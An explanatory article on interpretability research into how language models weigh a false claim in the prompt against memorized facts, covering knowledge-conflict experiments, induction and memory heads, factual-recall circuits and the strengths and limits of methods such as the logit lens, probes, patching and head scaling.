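# How language models choose between the prompt, their memory and "I don't know"

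## What competes when a language model answers a factual question?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the text ends in a factual question, the model can respond in three ways. It can give an answer that the prompt states or implies, called the in-context answer. It can give an answer it learned in training, called the memorized answer or parametric knowledge, because the network's parameters hold it. Or it can decline, saying that it does not know or lacks the information. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to find which components favour each response and how their contributions combine.

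The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" follows a template from Yu and colleagues' 2023 experiments on capital cities. London is the in-context answer, Warsaw is the memorized one, and a cautious model might reply that it cannot tell. Which city is right depends on the setting, because a novelist who has set up an alternative Europe wants London, while a user whose search tool has fetched a faulty page wants Warsaw.

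Other questions come with no answer in the prompt. If asked "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", a model can recall basketball. Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku paired Jordan's name with an unknown one, Michael Batkin. A model asked which sport Batkin plays has nothing to recall, so it can either decline or guess. If it replies "tennis" as confidently as it would answer about Jordan, it hallucinates, meaning it gives a fluent, confident answer that neither the prompt nor reliable memory supports.

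Declining to answer for lack of knowledge differs from refusing a harmful request. An assistant that declines to name Batkin's sport doesn't have the answer, while one that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the information, but its developers trained it to withhold it. The wording often overlaps ("I'm sorry, but I can't"), so an experiment that only counts such phrases can confuse the two.

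### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

In the Poland prompt, the text conflicts with the model's memory. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from two other kinds. In an inter-context conflict, two parts of the prompt contradict each other, as when one retrieved document names Warsaw and another names Kraków. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to the same question when it is worded differently, typically because its training data were inconsistent.

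The survey identifies two main causes of context-memory conflicts. Either the world has changed since training, or somebody has put false information into the documents or the conversation. The model has reason to trust the prompt in the first case and its memory in the second, but either way it faces a text that contradicts what it learned. The survey also notes that a conflict exists only relative to a particular model, since a false claim about a country's capital contradicts nothing in a model that never learned the capital. Experimenters therefore have to select questions that the model under test can answer from memory.

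*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of contradictions within the prompt and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence, which a prompt with a single false claim cannot reveal. On contradictions within memory, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identified only two notable earlier studies. Most of what researchers know about mechanisms concerns conflicts between the prompt and memory, and "knowledge conflict" without a qualifier usually means this last kind.

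### How a prompt becomes an answer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the older GPT models). A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If London's logit is one higher than Warsaw's, London is about 2.7 times as probable, and if it is three higher, about 20 times as probable.

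Between input and output, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and mˡ the output of its MLP sublayer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). The attention output is in turn a sum over separate attention heads. The final vector is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that any head or MLP sublayer has added on the way.

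An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights that sum to one to the current token and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed weighted average of their vectors to the current position. An MLP sublayer transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. At the end of the Poland prompt, an MLP sublayer can use the word "London" only if an attention head has already brought information about it there.

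A normalisation rescales the final vector, and a linear map then turns it into logits. With the scale held fixed, the difference between London's logit and Warsaw's splits exactly into one contribution per component. Answers compete in the sense that heads and MLP sublayers raise some logits and lower others, and the totals determine which token is most likely. The basic architecture has no separate switch between prompt and memory. Declining to answer competes in the same way, because a statement of ignorance also begins with a token, often "I", which has its own logit.

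### The copying route

The simplest way to produce an in-context answer is to copy it from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers that does this. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". The head in the earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the vector at "London" includes information about the "is" that precedes it. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, then attends from the final "is" to positions that come right after an earlier "is". Here that position is "London", so the head raises London's logit.

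Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two properties. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They measure both on random sequences of tokens shown twice, which the model can't have memorized from its training text. In small models, removing heads provided causal evidence that these heads matter for using context. The paper also claims that they account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt, but the evidence for this was correlational.

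The conflict experiments in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) use almost exactly this repeating form. But the question-and-answer version ends in "A:", and "London" did not follow "A:" anywhere earlier, so the literal rule has nothing to copy. Some looser match has to connect the question with the earlier sentence.

*HeadMem* (2026) identified attention heads that retrieve answers from long prompts. In Llama and Mistral models, these heads behave as a group like induction heads. The Llama heads averaged 0.195 on an induction score, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. In Qwen2.5, the corresponding heads attend to the matching word itself rather than to the word after it. Masking 16 of them lowered Qwen2.5's retrieval score from 71.5 to 44.1, which was lower than the score after masking any of 23 random sets of heads. The detected heads missed evidence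 that shared no token with the question, so this form of copying depends on overlap in wording.

Models can also copy whole words rather than individual tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second group of attention heads, called concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a multi-token word and carry the word's meaning as a unit. This group barely overlaps with the token-level heads. Without its token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate a list of words. With 32 of those heads removed, it paraphrased sentences that it had previously repeated verbatim. An answer in the prompt can therefore reach the output through either group of heads.

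### The recall route

Producing "basketball" for Michael Jordan takes more steps, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player. Geva and colleagues traced this kind of recall in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered queries per model, and found three steps.

1. The subject's last token gathers information about the subject. Early MLP sublayers enrich the vector there with many attributes at once. When Geva and colleagues translated that vector into vocabulary tokens, close to half of the top 50 were words associated with the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Cancelling the early MLP sublayers cut this share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 percent.
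2. Information about the requested relation ("plays the sport of") moves to the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject and add it at the last position. Blocking attention to the subject there cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent.

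The third step selects an attribute from the enriched subject vector. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average in that vector, but first in the output of the attention sublayer that extracted it. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention sublayer had the final answer as its top token.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a narrower case, how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The first two layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token. MLP sublayers 2 to 6 then look up the athlete, after which a simple linear readout can recover the sport. Later attention heads, notably head 20 in layer 16, pass the sport on to the output. The lookup hardly depended on context, since the sport could be recovered from the name alone. Recall therefore starts as soon as the name appears, regardless of the question that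 follows.

Both experiments left out names like Batkin, about which the model has no stored facts. Geva and colleagues kept only correct predictions, and the DeepMind team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50 percent probability. The experiments explain how successful recall works, but not what the same components do with an unfamiliar name.

The three steps are best taken as the main part of the process, because other mechanisms also contribute and their importance varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the localisation on 17 models. Early MLP sublayers mattered most in the GPT models and most Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention contributed as much or more. Models within a family can also differ, since Llama-3.2-3B also lost recall when they blocked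 early attention. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise the current picture as several mechanisms whose contributions add up, located at the subject, at the words for the relation and at the last token.

Attention heads help both to copy answers from the prompt and to recall them from memory, so attention can't be equated with the prompt and MLP sublayers with memory. In both cases, the last step is usually an attention head raising a logit, and Geva and colleagues found heads whose own parameters encode pairs of subjects and attributes. Researchers therefore distinguish context heads, which mainly raise the in-context answer, from memory heads, which mainly raise the memorized one.

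### What the methods can prove

Findings like these depend on a small set of techniques. Some only inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. Others change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

The logit lens applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. On the Poland prompt, it could show Warsaw leading halfway through and London overtaking it later. But intermediate layers may encode information in a different format from the last one, so the logit lens may miss an answer that is present. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a prompt on which the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a trained correction for each layer succeeded.

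Direct logit attribution applies the same readout to one component's output to measure how much that component contributes directly to each logit. It leaves out the component's indirect effects through other components. In the athlete circuit, head L16H20 placed information at the athlete's name, and much of the effect of the second to sixth most important heads came from that information. L16H20's direct contribution does not include this effect.

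A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct relied on most with the features to which the model's own True/False output was most sensitive. Only 2 of the top 16 were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random features. To test whether a model uses the information, Elazar and colleagues use a probe to find the direction that represents it, remove that direction from the activations and measure how much performance changes, as described in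 *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

Activation patching runs a model on two versions of a prompt, copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how the answer changes. Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored one component at a time to its value without the noise. They define a component's effect as how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer. A large effect shows that the answer depends on something in that activation but doesn't identify what that is. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studied image models that count objects, found positions where patching changed the count even though probes recovered little count information, and others where the count was easy to decode but patching had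 no effect.

Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If the answer changes, the component mattered on that prompt. If nothing changes, the component may still matter, because other components may carry the same information. When Choe and colleagues disrupted only the attention layers with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the measured effect fell by just 8 percent, but blocking attention across five consecutive layers substantially impaired recall. The effects of separate ablations also don't simply add together. Li and colleagues found that removing several heads at once can undo part of the gain from removing fewer.

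Attention heads and MLP sublayers each do many unrelated jobs, and networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs an activation vector from a few active directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, or latent, and researchers label it based on the texts that activate it. The label is an interpretation that still needs a causal test. The reconstruction is also imperfect.

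A transcoder is similar, but it reproduces an MLP sublayer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the sublayer's computation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all the MLP sublayers of an 18-layer model with transcoders, and the resulting model's top next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the remaining error back in, hold the attention patterns fixed and draw an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each feature drives later features and the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which may work differently, so they test it by perturbing features in the original. The graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did, which is a serious omission for copying because selecting "London" as the token to attend to is half the mechanism.

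Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations and observing the output. It can show that a direction is able to change an answer, but a strong intervention may also disturb unrelated behaviour or put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity as the open questions about such interventions. If adding an "unknown name" direction on the Jordan question makes a model say it doesn't know, the direction can cause the model to decline. To test whether the model relies on that direction when it declines without steering, researchers can remove it on the Batkin question and check whether the model names a sport.

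## When does a model follow the prompt rather than its memory?

An account of how a network chooses between London and Warsaw has to be consistent with how often models give each answer and what changes those rates. Since 2021, researchers have measured this by giving models text that contains false statements and counting how often they give each answer. The early results seemed to contradict each other.

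### Edited passages and coherent ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took a question with a passage that answers it and replaced every mention of the answer, so that in one passage the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They gave the edited passages to T5, a language model that they had trained to answer questions from retrieved text, and calculated a memorization ratio:

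M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer, and p_s is how often it gives the substitute.

A T5 model trained on Natural Questions, a standard question set, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, and a model trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75 percent. The remaining replies matched neither answer. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these and found that almost half named something not in the passage, so a conflict can also end in a hallucination. When they added edited passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent.

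Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, objected that swapping names produces incoherent text. For example, if London replaces Washington D.C. in a sentence about the American capital, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the wrong answer. They then asked eight models, including GPT-4, to choose between the memorized answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

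The models tended to keep their memorized answers when edited passages contradicted them, but to give them up when newly written passages did. When the models read two newly written passages that contradicted their memory and none that supported it, the memorization ratio was between 1.7 and 15.8 percent on PopQA, a collection of 14,000 questions about particular people, places and works. The same models read both kinds of passage, so differences between models can't explain the result.

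Xie and colleagues then added a passage that supported the memorized answer. With one passage on each side, the ratio rose to between 43 and 65 percent, which they call a strong confirmation bias. That description seems too strong for ChatGPT, which gave its memorized answer less than half the time. But with two passages on each side, every model favoured its memorized answer. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33 percent when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83 percent when it came last.

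Even an irrelevant passage could displace a memorized answer. When Xie and colleagues gave models only one such passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time. Llama2-7B chose "uncertain" 1.4 percent of the time and an irrelevant answer 92 percent of the time.

### Larger models and better-known facts

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used a much shorter conflict, a single false sentence like the one about Poland and London. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts for Pythia and GPT-2 models. They also counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and traced part of the model's choice between prompt and memory to individual attention heads.

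The more often a country occurred in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave more memorized answers, and this preference appeared first for the most frequent countries. Models were also more likely to give the false city from the prompt when it was a rare one such as Palikir than when it was a common one such as Beijing.

Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite on that last point. On questions close to its training data, T5 accepted a false name more often if the person was popular. Their experiment used people's names in full passages, so the two results may reflect different effects. A common name is easier to produce, but a famous capital also has a strong link to its own country, which may make a model less likely to accept a false claim about it.

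In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment in September 2026 on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries and added five other relations from ParaConflict, a dataset Li and colleagues had built for their study of attention heads.

Larger models again gave more memorized answers. Fouilhé and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every larger model gives more memorized answers than every smaller one and 0 if size and memorized answers are unrelated. Across all relations, the correlation was 0.53. The table shows their results for each relation. It also shows the change in memorized answers after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

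| Relation | Prompts | Memorized answers, mean of all models | Correlation with size | Change, Qwen3 (points) | Change, Ministral-3 Instruct (points) | Change, Ministral-3 Reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | 0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | 0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
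| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | 0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | 0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All relations | | 24% | 0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The trend is not uniform. The correlation averaged 0.85 among Qwen3 base models, but it was −0.56 for Pythia on company headquarters. Still, the trend appears in quite different experiments. T5's memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion, and *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that larger models also rely more on their memory when they write code.

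The effect of frequency was less general. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated each country's frequency from a general word list, because most of the newer models' training data is private. In 17 of the 31 models, memorized answers were clearly more common for countries whose names were more frequent. In Pythia-12B, their share rose from 10.9 percent for the rarest tenth of countries to 74.5 percent for the most common tenth. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the correlation was close to zero.

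Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Qwen3 may have learned rare countries as firmly as common ones from its 36 trillion tokens of training text, or the word list may not match that text. A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorized answer less than 3 percent of the time in every frequency group, so there was little room for frequency to have an effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because its base version gave the memorized answer 21 to 32 percent of the time across the groups and also showed no trend.

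### Ignorance can look like obedience

A model that answers "London" may never have learned the right answer, Warsaw. To check, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without the false claim. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never named the right author of a book, so their near-total acceptance of false authors isn't evidence that they prefer the prompt. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 percent or more of them.

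Missing knowledge also complicates the correlation between model size and memorized answers. Without a conflicting prompt, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13 percent of the facts and the largest recalled 53 percent. Larger models would therefore give more memorized answers even if they were equally likely to follow a prompt that contradicted a fact they had memorized. Consistent with this, the correlation is weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models recall well.

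Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, but a model can do that by reading the passage, without remembering the answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly points out that the memorization ratio can't distinguish models that defer to the text from models that never knew the original answer. Xie and colleagues guarded against this better by first asking each question without a passage and dropping those that the model answered with "unknown". They also dropped questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own supporting text.

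### Post-training has no single effect

Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made some models follow the prompt more and others less, depending on the model family. On average, Qwen3 models gave fewer memorized answers after post-training, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave more. Some individual models changed by more than these averages. On book authors, memorized answers fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct.

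*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), by contrast, found the same effect in all three model families it tested. Instruction-tuned models rejected a short false claim more often than their base versions did, but only when the claim was terse and unsupported. The Qwen3 results show that post-training does not always have this effect. Prompt format may explain part of the disagreement. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message to an assistant. They also cut generated answers off after ten tokens, which was too few for the reasoning models to reason before answering.

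### Small changes to the prompt

All 31 models gave the in-context answer more often when the prompt elaborated the false claim in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens than when it stated the claim in a bare sentence. The median increase was 19 points and the largest was 57. This result agrees with Xie and colleagues' findings.

The meaning of the added text may not explain all of this. Fouilhé and colleagues also put 128 tokens about plant cells between the claim and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of in-context answers from 29 to 93 percent, as if the text had supported the claim. In models outside the Pythia family, the effect of the same filler ranged from an increase of 22.8 points to a decrease of 38.8. Length alone therefore can't explain why coherent passages worked in every model.

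When the plant text came before the claim, putting the claim right next to the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the in-context answer only 40.7 percent of the time. If induction heads simply favoured the most recent text, this order should have raised the rate instead of lowering it. Stating the claim twice had a more predictable effect, bringing the rate to between 85 and 97 percent for every Pythia model.

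Fouilhé and colleagues also tested prompts that denied the false claim ("The capital of Poland is not London"). Pythia-12B then preferred the false city in 9 percent of cases, down from 51 percent when the prompt asserted the claim. Pythia-160M, the smallest model, preferred it in 97 percent of cases, about as often as when the prompt asserted the claim, so it seems to have picked up the city and ignored the "not".

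The wording of the question had the largest effect. After the same false claim, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer in 0 percent of cases when the prompt used the question-and-answer form, and in 95 percent when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The model has clearly memorized most capitals, and its near-zero rate of memorized answers in the frequency result came from the question-and-answer form.

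Fouilhé and colleagues give the largest swing as 95 points in their results but 80 in their abstract. The 95-point swing is the change in memorized answers for Qwen3-14B without filler, the largest such change among all 31 models. The lower figure matches a narrower comparison within the Pythia family, where rewording the question, with the same claim and filler, changed the share of in-context answers by at least 80 points. The GPT-2 models were much less sensitive, with swings of 7 to 16 points.

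Whether a model follows the prompt can also depend on how reliable the claim sounds. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told Qwen2.5-7B either that grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. On prompts of this kind, the model followed the confident version 90 percent of the time and the rumour 14 percent. But replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed the result by only about one point.

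The prompts had very different effects on the answer, but the preference for one city over the other became visible at a similar depth in every model family. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 prompts about capitals per condition and compared the log-probabilities of the two cities after each layer. The log-probabilities diverged clearly only in the second half of the network. The decision may begin earlier, in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

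### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that many of the contradictory findings come from comparing different situations. The framework distinguishes three of them and predicts what matters most in each:

- **Single source.** The model sees one document, and nothing in the prompt mentions its own answer. The quality of the document should matter most.
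- **Competition.** The conversation contains both the model's own answer and a document that contradicts it. How firmly the model knows the fact should matter most.
- **Task selection.** The instructions tell the model which source to use, and they should largely determine the answer.

Jeripity Venkata tested this on 450 PopQA questions and five models, using monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model knows a subject. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models answered the question themselves before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. Popularity made a clear difference in this second setup, where Claude followed the sentence on 95.3 percent of the least popular subjects and 71.7 percent of the most popular.

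The study reports this effect in odds, the chance of following the document divided by the chance of keeping the original answer. Each roughly 2.7-fold increase in page views (one unit on a natural log scale) lowered the odds by 31 to 40 percent, depending on the model. If a model follows the document 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and cutting those odds by 35 percent lowers the rate to about 85 percent. The subjects ranged from 27 to 492,490 views a month, a span of almost ten such increases.

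The evidence only partly supports the framework. Llama 4 Maverick resisted more on popular subjects even when it saw a single document, which the framework does not predict. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly resisted in either situation. The competition prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the two situations differed in more than the model's earlier answer. The experiment did not vary document quality, so the prediction for single sources depends on earlier work, mainly the contrast between edited and coherent passages.

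Missing knowledge may also explain some of the popularity effect. Without a document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. When one message contained both Llama's earlier answer and the false sentence, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0 percent of the questions it had gotten wrong and 56.6 percent of those it had gotten right.

Popularity may also be the wrong measure for facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicts a model's response better than its popularity. The more changeable the fact, the less a contradicting passage influenced the model's response, even though changeable facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of Wikidata edits as a proxy for changeability. But PopQA consists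 mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edits could concern any fact about the subject.

### What the task requires

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the contradiction the same and varied the task. They first asked six models about each fact in several wordings to find the answer each model consistently gave. They then paired the question with a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly.

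When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, it made almost no difference whether the passage contradicted the model's memory. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all of them did worse if it contradicted their memory. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 87.4 percent to 70.2 percent with plausible contradictions and to 41.6 percent with implausible ones.

Telling models to ignore the passage and answer from memory often failed too. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8 percent when the passage was implausible, and 33.7 percent when the passage plausibly contradicted its memory. Adding an explanation to the plausible passages raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2 to 85.5 percent when it had to use the passage, but lowered it from 25.7 to 4.1 percent when it had to use its memory. A method that makes models follow text more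 closely can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the task requires the passage or memory.

Memory also interferes when a model grades answers. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other. In one case, it rejected an answer about toothache because the advice was dangerous, even though the answer matched the passage.

Instructions worked much better in Jeripity Venkata's tests than in those of Sun and colleagues. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it 100 percent of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the document only 6 to 12 percent of the time, but Llama still followed it 51 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3 71 percent. The difference between the two studies probably has to do with the prompts. Jeripity Venkata's document was a single sentence that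 named the answer, so using it was close to copying, and the instruction to rely on memory also warned that the document might contain errors.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether models favor convincing text, but they looked at different properties, coherence and plausibility. Xie and colleagues found that models readily accept coherent passages, while Sun and colleagues found no consistent preference for plausible ones when the task was to answer from the passage. A fluent, consistent passage can still make an absurd claim, and swapping a name can leave a believable claim in a passage that contradicts itself.

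## How do copying and recall compete inside the network?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer from London to Warsaw even though the false sentence in the prompt stays the same. This can happen because copying and recall both run on the same prompt, and many components contribute to both cities' logits. The model answers with the city whose total is larger, even if the other route is still active. When the totals are close, changing a single component can therefore flip the answer.

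### An example with invented numbers

Suppose only four components affect the logits of London and Warsaw at the end of the Poland prompt. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Component | London | Warsaw | Effect on London's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context head (copies the city in the prompt) | +4.0 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Memory head (recalls Poland's capital) | +0.5 | +3.0 | −2.5 |
| Relation head (raises capital cities in general) | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
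| Late MLP sublayer | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |

London's total is 0.5 higher than Warsaw's, which makes London about 1.6 times as probable. Doubling the memory head's output puts Warsaw ahead, 10.0 to 8.0. Removing the context head also puts Warsaw ahead, 6.5 to 3.5. Removing the relation head leaves London's lead at 0.5, although that head helps raise both cities' totals above those of words that aren't cities.

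Real networks have hundreds of heads, which also affect the answer indirectly through later components. The table covers only direct contributions, so researchers can use it to choose which heads to test but not to be sure what changing them will do.

### Recall is already a sum

The memorized answer has several sources even when the prompt contains no false sentence. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They used direct logit attribution, but split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

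They found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- **Relation heads** read mainly from "is in the country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject.
- **Mixed heads** read from both places.
- **MLP sublayers** at the last token also raise many countries, without favouring the correct one.

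The model ranks Italy first because both the subject and the relation support it. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", it ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. France fits both the subject and the relation, while Belgium fits only the relation and Paris only the subject. Subject heads are also active when the question is about something else. One of them still raised the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

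Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the correct answer, each raises a different set of other answers, and their sum favours the correct answer even where a single component would not. They illustrate this with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for every even number, another adds 1 for every multiple of 3, and "false" always gets 1.5. "True" therefore beats "false" for 12, which gets 1 from both circuits, but not for 8 or 9, which get 1 from only one of them.

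The boundaries between the types of head are partly a matter of choice. For example, a head counts as a subject head if its contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. The study also doesn't measure how much each mechanism matters overall. It excluded prompts that a model could complete by copying, so applying its account to knowledge conflicts is an inference, though a natural one. London and Warsaw are both capital cities, so relation heads and MLP sublayers should raise the scores of both. The outcome would depend on the components that treat the two cities differently.

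### Scaling a single head

The first of three studies that shaped this field, by Yu and colleagues, looked for such components in models that are small and old by today's standards. It mainly used Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads. The researchers took 100 prompts on which the model had answered with the false capital and 100 on which it had answered with the real one, then used direct logit attribution to measure how strongly each head favoured one city over the other. The results varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured the same side.

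They then multiplied the candidate heads' value vectors, which carry the information each head moves, by a factor α. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution and a negative number reverses it. The most effective memory head was head 7 in layer 15, with α = −0.7. Across all 62,992 prompts, this change raised the share of in-context answers from 26 to 86 percent and cut memorized answers from 43 to 4 percent.

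This reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it. In the invented example, a factor of −0.7 would turn the memory head's +3.0 for Warsaw into −2.1. The experiment shows that the head can control the answer on these prompts, but not that the model depends on this head alone to recall capitals.

Pushing the model towards its memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised memorized answers only from 43 to 50 percent, and reversing the context head had a similarly small effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because MLP sublayers hold much of the factual knowledge. Amplifying the context head raised in-context answers by 12 points, but memorized answers fell by about 20, so some replies contained neither city. Training frequency still influenced the answers after this change, whereas reversing the memory head removed that influence.

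The large effect may be partly due to how the replies began. Before the intervention, 7,961 replies began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92 percent of those gave the false city. The false sentence in the prompt begins with the same words, so a reply that repeats them gives induction heads an exact match to continue. Almost a third of the unmodified model's replies contained neither city, and most of these just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

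The memory head seems to help recall places, a much narrower role than switching between prompt and memory in general. When Yu and colleagues translated the main directions in its weights into words, many were geographical. One direction promoted "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta", and another promoted "Greek" and "Athens". They then applied the same change to CounterFact, a collection of facts from many fields, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". Memorized and in-context answers both became less common, and more replies gave neither.

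### Raising one answer or lowering the other

An attention head can favour the memorized answer without recalling it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found this in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using 10,000 CounterFact prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. They mainly studied GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, and checked the results on Pythia-6.9B.

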